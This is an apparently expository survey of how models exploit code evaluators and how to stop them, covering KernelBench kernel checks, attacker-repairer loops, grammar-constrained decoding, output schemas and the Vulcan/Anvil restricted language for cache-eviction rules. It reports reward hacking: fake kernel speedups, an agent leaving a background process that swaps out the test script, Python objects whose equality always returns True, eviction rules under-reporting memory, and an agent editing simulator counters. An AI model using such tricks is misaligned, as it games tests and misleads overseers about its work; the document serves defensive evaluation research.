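*Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) describes a static check that KernelBench's developers added in January 2026. The check searches a candidate's text for suspicious patterns, such as PyTorch's ready-made operations or an error handler that falls back on them. Users have to turn the check on, and they choose which patterns lead to rejection and which only to a warning. Text matching is fast enough to scan large collections of existing kernels.

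Such a check is also easy to evade, because it examines a program's text rather than its behaviour. A program can assemble the name of a forbidden function from fragments while it runs, and a kernel that never runs can still satisfy a rule that requires CUDA code. One reviewer suggested analysing the program's syntax tree instead, which would handle unusual spelling and layout better but would still miss names assembled at run time. The reviewer also suggested measuring whether the kernel runs and takes up most of the time. That would catch a kernel included only to satisfy the rule, but not the all-zero softmax, which can be a real kernel that runs the whole time.

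Checking a kernel's measured time against the hardware's speed limit can catch false speedups without a list of known exploits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100 GPU. This takes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second. Moving the matrices to and from memory takes less time than the arithmetic, so the minimum time is about 0.14 milliseconds, and any shorter measurement means something is wrong.

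Moderate exploits can stay within the limit. If a genuine kernel takes 0.28 milliseconds, a fake one can still show a speedup of nearly 2. The limit also has to reflect the work the task requires, which may be much less than the PyTorch code does. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, for example, only rescales the rows of the other matrix, so a kernel that skips the zeros can genuinely be many times faster than a full multiplication. Lange and colleagues reported a speedup of at least 50 for this and other operations, so a speedup can't be judged fake by its size alone. KernelBench's *Evaluation* guide still recommends treating any speedup above 2 with suspicion.

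*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) builds the speed limit into the score, giving a candidate 0.5 for matching a fixed baseline and 1 for reaching the limit. The benchmark also locks the GPU's clock speed, clears its cache and runs candidates in separate processes. When the researchers ran their own optimising agent on the benchmark, they flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions as exploits. They also removed problems whose definitions allowed shortcuts.

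KernelGuard combines static rules and speed limits with a language model that acts as a judge. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues tested it in three live competitions in which people and coding agents submitted kernels for AMD chips. The evaluator's code was public. Experts wrote the first rules, and when the judge confidently identified an exploit, its finding became a new rule, so detecting the same exploit again took almost no resources. According to SinatrasC's *KernelGuard*, users can also choose a stricter profile that flags more submissions for review.

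Before the competitions used KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) contained exploits. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) did. The whole period lasted 32 days. This is good evidence that KernelGuard works under real conditions, but some of the decline could come from changes in who took part or from exploits that nobody recognised.

Another approach is to time something the kernel cannot reach. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a complete system for running language models and uses a separate process to measure how long users wait for the first and later tokens. Moving work to another stream doesn't reduce the measured time, because the user still waits for that work. The drawback is that a better kernel may only slightly reduce the total time, so the measurement gives the search less guidance.

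Not all kernel-writing systems have such defences yet. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists their measures against cheating as of November 2026 and found none stated for some, including AlphaEvolve.

### An attacker and a repairer

Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs. In their loop, one agent attacks the evaluator by trying to get a high score without solving the task. A second agent, the repairer, changes the evaluator to block the attack. A solver then checks that legitimate solutions still pass, and the loop discards the change if they don't. The attacker can read the evaluator's code, and the repairers share their work across tasks.

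They ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both attacker and repairer. They then tested the repaired evaluator for matrix multiplication against two stronger models that had no access to the evaluator's code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 0% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 61% to 0%.

| Version of the evaluator | Gemini, given known exploits | Gemini, no hints | Claude, no hints | Honest kernels accepted (Gemini / Claude) |
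|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 2% | 98% / 90% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 2% | 98% / 92% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% / 92% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% / 92% |
| Final round, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |

The "relaxed" versions exist because the loop made the evaluator too strict. To save time, Zhong and colleagues used KernelBench's own PyTorch solution as the solver. It never calls the standard function for loading custom CUDA code, so the loop did not detect when a repair blocked that function. The final evaluator rejected every honest kernel in the test. They fixed this afterwards by giving the repairer an honest kernel that had failed and asking for the smallest change that would let it pass. At round 5, the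 same relaxation let most of Gemini's attacks succeed again. By round 8, the evaluator had enough other defences that it no longer needed the excessive ones.

The zeros are less conclusive for guided search than they look. Each no-hint result comes from 49 attacks. If the true success rate were 1%, 49 attacks would still have a 61% chance of producing no successes, while a search with 500 candidates would almost certainly find the exploit. The attackers also received no scores to learn from. Finally, an attack counted as a success only if it reported a speedup of at least 12, so a fake speedup of 3 would not have counted, although it could easily win a search.

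### Does patching ever end?

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand because, in its experience, new exploits appear after every repair and are often harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues' repairs did stop a fixed set of outside attacks, whose success rate reached 0% by round 8 and stayed there. But their own attacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. Without access to the code or shared repairs, the loop stopped finding exploits after two rounds, yet Claude's success rate was still 61%, so a loop may stop finding exploits just because its attacker is weak.

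KernelBench is also a favourable case. Its tasks share one evaluator, so each repair helps all of them, and the final version of the evaluator for matrix multiplication contained repairs from 13 other tasks. Many exploits also depend on the same few conditions, such as the candidate running in the same process as the timer, so isolating the candidate blocks several exploits at once.

Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has more varied tasks and tests. On 77 of its tasks, the loop reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of successful exploits from 39% to 17% without hints, but only from 50% to 39% when the model was given known exploits as hints. The share of honest solutions that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In the most successful known exploit, the agent leaves a program running in the background that replaces the test script as soon as the script appears. This exploit still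 worked in 73% of attempts after the repairs. One task, which asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, cannot be repaired by changing its tests, because the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

Repeated patching is therefore most promising against exploits that tamper with the measurement, provided the evaluator is small and the attacker is strong. It is much less likely to work against a kernel that misbehaves only on rare inputs. Martínez and Sorensen note that a softmax kernel could work correctly until it receives a hidden trigger value. If the trigger is a specific 64-bit value, random tests would need about 10¹⁹ attempts to find it.

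### What a proof would settle

A proof can cover all inputs. Martínez and Sorensen had coding agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which each kernel comes with a specification and a proof that a computer can check. A softmax kernel that returns zeros, returns whatever was left in memory, or has a hidden trigger cannot meet a specification of softmax. Kuiper also rules out memory errors and data races, in which threads interfere with one another. The agents produced kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, although a few technical lemmas about memory access remain unproved.

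The paper counts 14 tasks for which the proof guarantees exactly the right floating-point result, though an appendix marks 22 as exact. For the rest, the proof shows that the kernel would be correct if the computer did not round numbers, but it sets no limit on the rounding error. Martínez and Sorensen tried a textbook matrix multiplication on a task with very long sums, and its result differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5, only because it added the numbers in a different order. A more careful way of adding reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same specification, so numerical tests are still necessary.

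The proof also covers only the kernel, not the code that calls it. Early on, the agents submitted wrappers that just called PyTorch, and test scripts with tolerances loose enough to pass. Martínez and Sorensen banned these, searched the code for commands that skip a proof, and reviewed every solution by hand. Someone also has to check that the specification describes the right operation, though a specification is usually much shorter than the kernel and can be reused for many kernels.

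A proof of correctness also does not establish how fast a kernel is. A correct kernel could still look faster than it is because the baseline is slow or the timer misses part of its work. Restricting the language could help. If the model may write only the Kuiper kernel, and the evaluator supplies all the code that launches and times it, the model cannot replace the clock or slow down the PyTorch code. Kuiper kernels would still have to become faster, since those written so far cannot compete with hand-tuned CUDA.

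*KernelArmor* (2026) checks a narrower property, memory and thread safety, in ordinary CUDA code during the search. In one version of the experiment, the search accepted a new best kernel only if it passed this check. Without that requirement, 12 of 77 runs ended with a kernel that passed. One of the rejected kernels had a speedup of 6.4 and had passed the ordinary tests, but it used an integer calculation that overflows on very large inputs.

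Rewarding correctness alone would let models pass with slow kernels. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 213 broken CUDA programs to repair. The models sometimes replaced an optimised kernel with a simpler, slower one that passed the tests. Changing how much speed a repair had to preserve shifted the measured success rate by up to 40 percentage points.

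## How grammars and output schemas restrict what a model can write

A model that can write only a Kuiper kernel cannot replace the clock that times the kernel. One way to enforce this limit is to reject unsuitable programs after the model has written them. Another is grammar-constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing them. It acts on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time.

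### From a grammar to a mask

A grammar is a set of rules that determines which texts are allowed. At each step, the model gives every token a probability of coming next. The decoder, the program that picks tokens using these probabilities, then finds which tokens could still lead to an allowed text. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. It then draws a token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The token that ends the text is available only when the text is complete.

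Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, write this as a formula. If P(v) is the model's probability for token v after the text so far, and M is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), with the sum over all u in M,

for v in M, and 0 for all other tokens. Suppose a field must contain a number, and the model gives 0.5 to the digit 0, 0.2 to the digit 1 and 0.3 to a quotation mark, which would start a string. The mask removes the quotation mark, so the digits get 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29.

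Finding M is the difficult part. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out that an ordinary compiler cannot do it because it checks whole programs. For example, if `name` is a string and the language forbids adding a number to a string, `1 + name` is an error. But the decoder must not block it, since the model may be about to write `1 + name.length`.

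Checking every token in the vocabulary can also be too slow. When Mündler and colleagues tried it with their type checker, every task exceeded the five-minute limit. Their decoder instead draws a token and checks only that one. If the token fails, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws again, which gives the same probabilities as masking every invalid token in advance. With one small model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time.

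### What each kind of constraint can express

The simplest constraint is a data schema, which fixes the names of the fields in an answer and the type of value in each. In one of Tuccio and colleagues' tasks, the model classifies scientific abstracts by filling in two fields, each of which accepts only labels from a fixed list.

A context-free grammar can express more because its rules can refer to themselves. It can require brackets to match at any depth, which is enough for most of a programming language's syntax. But it cannot keep track of which names a program has already used. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a grammar for TOML, a configuration file format. The grammar allows a file to define the same key twice, which TOML forbids, and one model made this mistake in 66 of 1,000 files.

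Combining grammars slightly widens the range of constraints a decoder can enforce. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) gives the example of one grammar that requires as many a's as b's and another that requires as many b's as c's. A decoder that applies both can enforce equal numbers of all three, which no single context-free grammar can do.

Type constraints cover a much larger share of real mistakes than syntax constraints do. Mündler and colleagues found that about 94% of the compilation errors in their models' TypeScript code were type errors, and only 6% were syntax errors. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but the function needs a string. The decoder searches for operations that turn a number into a string, so it permits `.toString()` and blocks a comma, which would pass the number on unchanged.

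The most expressive constraints concern what a program means. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats an unfinished text as the set of all programs it could become, and removes those that break the constraint. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. The decoder blocks another plus sign because it would make 2, an even number, part of the sum. It allows another 2 because the text could still become `1+221`.

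They used this method to make models rewrite short programs without changing what the programs compute, as judged by a list of rewriting rules. When instructed to mark where the code begins and ends, CodeLlama-13B succeeded in 13 of 50 runs without constraints, 15 with a grammar and 38 with the constraint on meaning. Checking took roughly as long as generating the tokens.

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to three kinds of error in C programs: dividing by zero, following a null pointer and using a variable before it has a value. It translates the unfinished program into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to check whether any safe completion exists. If the model has written `16 / num` without first ruling out that `num` is zero, nothing it adds later can make that line safe, so the decoder has to block it.

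No algorithm can always decide whether an unfinished program has a completion with a given meaning, even if checking any finished program is easy. Both systems therefore approximate. In AGDecode's tests, 22% to 25% of the solver's queries reached the five-second time limit. The decoder provisionally accepted those tokens, but it could not go back if a later query showed that one was a mistake. Maghera and colleagues give examples of unsafe code that the system blocked, but they don't report an overall success rate.

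### Rejecting finished programs

A static check with rejection can enforce many of the same rules with simpler tools, such as an ordinary compiler or type checker, because it inspects finished programs. It also works with models whose providers do not reveal the token probabilities that a mask needs. However, one forbidden word near the start wastes the whole attempt.

Princis and colleagues compared the two approaches on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Sampling whole programs until one passed, with up to five tries, solved 57.6% of the tasks in 5.7 seconds each. Checking during generation solved 60.7% in 3.2 seconds. Part of the speedup came from generating five candidates in parallel, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking early.

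Another advantage of rejection is that it preserves the relative probabilities of valid programs, which masking does not. If the model makes one valid program twice as probable as another, it stays twice as probable after the invalid programs are discarded.

### How masking distorts the choice

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to token A and 0.1 to token B. After A, only 1% of what the model would write is grammatical, and after B all of it is. The mask permits both tokens, because each has at least one grammatical continuation, so the decoder still picks A 90% of the time. It then has to force the text into the 1%. Among the grammatical texts the model would write by itself, the share that starts with A is

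0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%.

Rejection would give the correct 8%, but only 10.9% of attempts would pass, so it would need about nine attempts per accepted text.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in real code. The task is to find the rank of a matrix with PyTorch. The model's first choice, `matrix_rank`, no longer exists in the installed version. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is correct, but the mask permits the token `matrix` because other functions start with it. Once the model has written `matrix_`, the decoder blocks `rank`, which had a probability of 99.59%, and the most probable token left is `power`. The probability of the wrong function, `matrix_power`, rises from 0.20% to 57.70%.

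If a constraint in a guided search blocks the usual way of writing a solution but permits a rare exploit that starts with the same tokens, masking could make the exploit hundreds of times more frequent. A restriction that removes one exploit might therefore make another more common. The arithmetic is the same as for `matrix_power`, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on exploits.

### Repairing the distortion

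To compute the correct probabilities, the decoder must estimate how likely the text after each token is to be valid. Grammar-aligned decoding starts by assuming that any continuation will be valid. Each time the decoder runs into forbidden tokens, it lowers its estimates for the text that led there and uses the new estimates for its next sample. The first samples can therefore be as distorted as those produced with an ordinary mask.

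AdapTrack uses similar estimates but can go back within the same sample. In the PyTorch example, finding that `matrix_rank` is unavailable lowers the correct probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. The decoder keeps that start with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise returns to the beginning and picks another token. Li and colleagues prove that this gives the right relative probabilities to the texts the decoder has explored so far.

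One test of AdapTrack used 419 TensorFlow functions whose names had changed between versions. DeepSeek Coder chose the right name 6% of the time without constraints, 11% with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. The test used functions that the models tended to call by their old names, so it suits the method unusually well. On ordinary programming tasks, the gains over masking were at most a few percentage points, and some models did worse with AdapTrack than with no constraint.

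Princis and colleagues found that grammar-aligned decoding solved 68.9% of the MBPP tasks, compared with 60.7% for ordinary sampling with the same constraints, but it took 84 seconds per task instead of 3.

### When a constraint blocks correct programs

Two studies of type constraints report results that seem to conflict. Mündler and colleagues report that the constraints cut compilation errors by 75% on one set of tasks and 56% on another, whereas a perfect syntax constraint would have cut them by only 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests also rose slightly, from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5-32B on the first set. But when Biagiola and colleagues used the same constraint with the same model on translated versions of those tasks, the share of working programs fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

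The two groups differ mainly in when they applied the constraint. Mündler and colleagues first generated programs without it, kept those that compiled, and regenerated only the rest with it. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. The constraint covers only part of TypeScript, and it would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that one model generated.

One of these programs calls a function `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the constraint does not. With the constraint on, the model wrote `is`, could not continue with `Palindrome`, and completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but did not work. Type constraints therefore seem useful for repairing programs that fail to compile, but harmful as a general filter unless they cover nearly the whole language.

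The TOML experiment shows that even a small gap in a grammar can matter. Biagiola and colleagues compared a complete grammar with versions that banned optional spaces, which don't change a file's meaning. The table gives the percentage of files that matched the reference answer.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" | No optional spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 | 33.9 |
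| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 | 15.7 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a lot and made no difference to the largest, which rarely made syntax errors. Banning a single space made 97% of the largest model's attempts run out of time or tokens, while banning comments made almost no difference. How much a restriction hurts results therefore depends more on how often the model would have used the forbidden form than on what the restriction removes from the language. Before a long search, it makes sense to generate some programs without the constraint and count how many good ones the constraint would reject.

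Training can also adapt a model to a constraint. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded models for programs that passed the type constraint. This reduced the number of attempts that ran out of time or tokens, and Qwen2.5-32B's success rate with the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. But the reward did not depend on whether a program worked. After this training, when Gemma-2-2B wrote without the constraint, more of its programs compiled (97.9% instead of 91.8%) but fewer worked (32.8% instead of 35.7%). Biagiola and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward, which favoured programs that had correct types but did the wrong thing.

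GrammarRL trains a model with two rewards. One measures how probable the output is given the input, and the other measures how well a frozen copy of the model could reconstruct the input from the output. Either reward alone can lead to useless answers that still follow the grammar. On one task, training an 8-billion-parameter model with only the second reward lowered its score from 75 to 60, while training with both raised it to 79. Using both rewards gained an average of 9.8 points across classification, finding names in text and translation into written sign-language symbols. Tuccio and colleagues did not test programming, and a new grammar would need new training.

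The TreeCoder results help separate the effect of constraining form from the effect of testing. CodeLlama-7B solved 32.3% of the MBPP tasks without constraints, 34.0% with a syntax check, 47.5% with a type and syntax check, and 60.0% when candidates had to pass some of the unit tests. Those tests can run only on a finished program, so the largest gain over the unconstrained model came from an evaluator that selects among candidates. Princis and colleagues also used private tests to measure success, so the gain is unlikely to be just overfitting.

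### Room to reason

A common objection to constrained decoding is that it harms reasoning. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and it solves hard problems partly by writing out intermediate steps. If the grammar permits only the final answer, the model has to start its answer without writing those steps first.

CRANE, a method published in 2025, lets the model reason in free text and applies the grammar only to the parts that must be formal, such as the final answer. The free text leaves room for intermediate steps, and the evaluator still receives an answer in the required form.

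Princis and colleagues did something similar with DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model trained to reason before answering. Without constraints, it almost never followed the instruction to output only code. They let it finish reasoning, then required the answer to start with a Python function definition and contain no capital letters after the first line, which mostly keeps out English sentences. With these constraints, it solved 54.6% of the tasks. They did not test the same constraints from the first token, so the result shows that constraining the model after it reasons works, but not how much harm the delay avoids.

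In guided search, the evaluator should also ignore the free text. If the evaluator is a language model that reads the reasoning as well as the constrained answer, the search can raise a wrong answer's score by finding persuasive reasoning.

### A schema that removes an exploit

Python puzzles show how a restriction on form closes a loophole. Each puzzle has a validator `f`, and the model writes a function `g` whose result must make `f` return True. One puzzle asks for a three-character string that occurs more than eight times in the digits of 8^2888. That number has about 2,600 digits, so a typical three-digit string occurs in it only two or three times. One model returned an object that contained only the character `8`, which occurs far more often, but had a reported length of 3.

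A more general trick works on many puzzles. When Python evaluates `a == b`, it can run a comparison method that belongs to one of the objects, and a program can define that method to always return True. If the model returns such an object, the validator's comparisons run code that the model wrote. Another model used a similar trick to "solve" a puzzle that asked for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem.

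About 80 open-weight models tried 250 of these puzzles ten times each. Ten to fifteen models produced nearly all the exploits. More than a tenth of gpt-oss-120b's apparent solutions were exploits. In every family tested, the version that reasons before answering produced 2 to 23 times as many exploits as the version that does not. A few of the puzzles had no legitimate solution, which probably raised the exploit rates, but no model's output pointed this out.

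A static check caught these exploits after the programs were written. It parses each program and looks for about 60 special methods that an object could redefine, and for changes to Python's own functions or to the validator. It also has to follow aliases, since a program can store the validator's settings under another name and change them there. The check correctly classified all 70 labelled exploits and 26 legitimate solutions. However, its developers had refined it on labelled examples, so it could still miss a new kind of exploit.

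A schema needs no such list. If the answer must be a number, a string or a list of these, written as plain text, the evaluator reads the text and creates the Python values itself. The answer `"8"` then has length 1, and the model cannot define an object that equals everything. None of the model's code runs, so the model cannot change Python's functions or the validator either. Numbers must still be defined carefully, because Python's standard reader for JSON, a common text format for data, accepts `NaN`, a special value that is not equal to itself and can therefore pass some badly written checks.

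If the schema restricts the model to writing the answer itself, the model can no longer compute it with a program. For the puzzle about 8^2888, it would have to search thousands of digits token by token. A better arrangement is to run the model's program in a separate process and pass only its output, as plain data, to the validator. Wang and colleagues did this with circle packings by making each program save its solution to a file. The evaluator then enforces the schema when it reads the program's output, so the model can write any code.

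An output schema does not work when people want the program itself, as with GPU kernels. A restricted language can then limit what the model writes instead, as Anvil does for cache-eviction rules and SafeStan does for probabilistic programs.

### Exploits in a permitted form

A grammar or schema blocks only the exploits that need a form it forbids. The one-transaction schedule and the points that cut off the arches in the triangle problem were both ordinary lists of numbers. If a puzzle's validator checks that every number in a list is prime but doesn't check the list's length, the empty list passes, and a schema that only requires a list of numbers allows it too.

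Grammars for programs have the same weakness. In one of Nagy and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama-7B had to rewrite a program in a small language. The model began with an English sentence introducing its answer, and the grammar accepted the sentence because a row of words can also be parsed as a series of function calls. A constraint on meaning, which required the new program to be equivalent to the original, blocked the sentence because its words were undefined names. But that constraint needs a reference program, which most searches for new programs don't have.

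Few studies seem to have directly measured how much constrained decoding reduces exploits. The experiments with type constraints, AdapTrack, TreeCoder and GrammarRL measured compilation errors, tests passed or answer quality, but did not compare exploit rates with and without a constraint. The puzzles would suit such a comparison. The same models could return arbitrary objects in one condition and plain data in the other, and a second validator could independently check the accepted answers.

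## Cache-eviction rules written in a restricted language

Anvil is a restricted language for rules that manage computer resources, such as cache-eviction rules. A cache is a small, fast store that holds copies of data from a larger, slower one. When the cache is full, an eviction rule picks an object to remove to make room for a new one. If a requested object is in the cache, the request is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the system has to fetch the object from the slower store. The hit rate is the share of requests that are hits.

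First-in-first-out (FIFO) removes the object that entered first, and least recently used (LRU) removes the one that has gone longest without a request. Suppose a cache has room for two objects and the requests are A, B, A, C, A. Under both rules, the first A and the B are misses, the second A is a hit, and C is a miss. To make room for C, FIFO removes A and misses the last request, while LRU removes B and gets a hit. The hit rate is 20% for FIFO and 40% for LRU, and LRU has 25% fewer misses.

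In *VULCAN*, a study from the University of Texas at Austin, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) tested 17 existing cache-eviction rules on 106 traces, which are recorded sequences of requests. No rule was the best on even half of the traces. Writing a new rule by hand for every system would take too long, so they used guided search.

### Rules that under-reported their memory

Each candidate rule ran in libCacheSim, an open-source simulator that replays a trace and counts the misses. It can process more than 20 million requests per second, so each test takes little time. Many eviction rules store data about each object, such as how often users have requested it, and this data also takes up memory. Each rule therefore has to specify how many bytes it stores per object, and the simulator adds that number to the object's size when it checks whether the cache has room.

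Dwivedula and colleagues ran fifty rounds of evolutionary search with Claude Opus 4.5 on ten traces. Several of the resulting rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40. The simulator therefore admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the hit rate.

If a cache holds 1,000,000 bytes and each object takes up 140 bytes, 100 for the object itself and 40 for extra data, 7,142 objects fit. If the rule reports only 16 bytes of extra data, the simulator counts 116 bytes per object and admits 8,620 objects, about 21% more. Those objects would actually need 1,206,800 bytes.

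The advantage shrinks as objects grow. With 4,096-byte objects, the same false report makes room for only 0.6% more. The ten traces record disk requests, which are often for several thousand bytes, so the effect in this experiment may have been small, but it is hard to tell from the published figures. After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the reports, the best rule had 1.2% to 13.66% fewer misses than FIFO, depending on the trace. According to an appendix, the range before the correction was 3% to 5.1%, but removing an unfair advantage should not have raised the top figure. Also according to the appendix, all fifty rules under-reported, not just several.

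In a second experiment, a Claude Code agent could read and edit the simulator's code. It produced ten rules in separate runs, and four of them changed internal counters that rules are only supposed to read. Another bug was a double free, which releases the same piece of memory twice and may crash the program or corrupt its data. The tests missed it because the faulty code ran only on requests to delete a particular object, and the evaluator never sent one.

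According to the appendix, several of the agent's rules also overwrote the field `next_access_vtime` with the current time. In one of libCacheSim's trace formats, this field records when the object will next be requested. A rule that read it could keep the objects that users were about to request, but a real cache has no access to future requests. Dwivedula and colleagues don't report any rule that did this, but a search with access to the field could easily find one.

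### An exploit or a bug?

The false reports raised the score without improving the cache, so they count as exploits regardless of why the model produced them. The study treats the under-reporting as a bug in the main text but calls it reward hacking in the appendix. The experiment doesn't show why the model wrote 16. It would be an easy mistake, since a programmer who stores one more value per object has to remember to change a number elsewhere in the code.

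Selection has the same effect either way. Suppose another rule that uses 40 bytes mistakenly reports 64. The simulator admits only 6,097 of the 100-byte objects, 15% fewer than it should, and the search will probably drop the rule because of its low score. Even if a model made both mistakes equally often, most of the surviving rules would report too little. Selection may not have been necessary in this experiment, because the model seems to have erred in only one direction.

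Other bugs may not affect the score. Dwivedula and colleagues give no indication that the double free or the overwritten counters improved the hit rate. Selection neither favours nor removes such bugs, so they can remain in a rule until the search ends.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a coding error that let two evolved rules score almost as well as a full cache. The cache holds intermediate results for each token of a prompt so that a language model does not have to compute them again. A rule had to keep the k most useful tokens and discard the rest. The code sorted the tokens so that the best k came last, then selected them with `[-k:]`. The two rules lacked `[-k:]`, so they kept every token. They scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a cache with nothing removed. With `[-k:]` restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0.

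The same omission later affected a longer search. By iteration 1,073, the search had found its best legitimate rule, which scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program without the `[-k:]` scored 95.6 and became the new best, and the search did not keep the legitimate rule.

Looking only for programs that seem to cheat may therefore be a mistake. In their circle-packing study, Ishibashi and colleagues used a reviewing agent to decide whether each program addressed the problem or exploited the evaluator. An eviction rule with one wrong number does address the problem, so such a reviewer could well let it through.

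The fix for the missing `[-k:]` was to count the tokens a rule returns and reject the rule if the number is wrong. This check barely restricts legitimate rules, but it has to fit the kind of rule. The study's best rule needs a looser check because it keeps tokens in blocks of 20 and can't always keep exactly the number requested. The evaluator could handle the false reports in a similar way, by measuring how much memory a rule allocates instead of relying on the rule's own figure. But that would not stop a rule from changing the simulator's counters or freeing memory twice.

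### What the model may write in Vulcan

Vulcan, a system by Dwivedula and colleagues, restricts the model to writing a decision function that keeps no data between calls. Beforehand, a developer writes a template of about 60 to 100 lines, which collects the raw data, controls when the rule runs and carries out the rule's decisions.

The function can take one of two forms. A RANK function scores every candidate object. Trusted code then sorts the objects by score and, in a cache, evicts the one with the lowest. A VALUE function takes the state of the system and returns a single number, such as the speed at which a processor should run. A task that needs both kinds of decision can combine the two forms.

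Good rules often depend on history, so Vulcan also has a library of listeners. These are tested modules that track running averages, recent values, percentiles and similar statistics. The model chooses which listeners to attach to which data, and its function can then read their results.

One sample function for cache eviction attaches a listener that tracks how recently each object entered the cache. It scores each object as the negative of the time since its last request, and multiplies that score by six for the newest tenth of the objects. An older object idle for 50 seconds scores −50, while a new one idle for 10 seconds scores −60, so the cache evicts the new one first. New objects that aren't requested again soon therefore leave quickly.

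The model writes the function in Anvil, which looks like C++ but has far fewer features. It has numbers, arithmetic, conditions, mathematical functions and loops with a fixed limit. It leaves out pointers, arrays, heap allocation (asking the system for new memory while the program runs), recursion and loops without a limit. Vulcan uses a parser to check the finished function and reject it if it contains anything outside the permitted features, rather than masking tokens as grammar-constrained decoding does. A compiler then translates accepted functions into ordinary C in under a second.

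### What each restriction prevents

The interface and the language solve different problems. The interface stops the false reports because the function stores no data about the objects and so has nothing to report. The listeners that store this data are part of the trusted code. The interface also limits the data the function can read. For cache eviction, the function can read each object's size, number of requests, time of entry and time of last request, plus the current time and a list of recently evicted objects, but not the time of the next request.

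Anvil alone would not have prevented the false reports. If the interface required a function that returns the number of bytes used, the model could write one in Anvil that always returns 16. That function would be safe to run but would still give the wrong answer.

Anvil does guarantee that a function runs safely. The language has no pointers or arrays, so a function cannot read or write memory that does not belong to it. It has no heap allocation, so a function cannot leak memory or free it twice, and no recursion or unlimited loops, so every function must eventually stop. These guarantees hold for every function the parser accepts, even on untested inputs, so they would have ruled out the double free. They also prevent a function from bypassing its interface, whereas a C++ function with the same inputs and outputs could use a pointer to reach the simulator's counters.

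The guarantees depend on the code outside Anvil. If a listener has a memory bug, a function that calls it can still crash. People therefore have to check the listeners, but only once, because many tasks can share them. The evaluator also has to count the memory that listeners use. A listener that keeps an object's last five request times, at eight bytes each, needs at least 40 bytes per object. If the evaluator did not count those bytes, the model could attach ever longer histories without raising its measured memory use, and the original gap would reappear in the trusted code.

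A function that is guaranteed to stop can still run for a very long time. Three nested loops of 10,000 steps each always finish, but they take a trillion steps. The evaluator in the cache experiments therefore also gave each candidate at most 100 seconds to process a million requests.

A narrow interface would probably have prevented another exploit that Cheng and colleagues saw when they let the model rewrite whole files. The program had to send data to several cloud regions as cheaply as possible, and the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the route. One rewrite left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%.

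### When the interface is too narrow

A restriction can also exclude most of the good rules. Dwivedula and colleagues tested a much narrower interface on the same ten traces. A standard rule, either LRU or FIFO, first picked eight objects, and the function the model wrote then chose which of them to evict. The function received detailed statistics about each object, and the search again ran for fifty rounds.

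| Eviction rule | Fewer misses than FIFO, across the traces |
|---|---|
| Standard LRU | 0.04–7.53% |
| Model chooses among eight objects picked by LRU | 0.05–7.76% |
| Model chooses among eight objects picked by FIFO | 0.01–0.19% |
| Model writes the whole rule, after correction | 1.2–13.66% |
| Coding agent writes the whole rule | 0.2–23% |

None of the narrow rules had a safety bug, but they were hardly better than the standard rules they started from. This is probably because the function can choose from only eight objects, about 0.1% of a cache that holds 7,142. If none of the eight is a good choice, the function has to evict a useful object.

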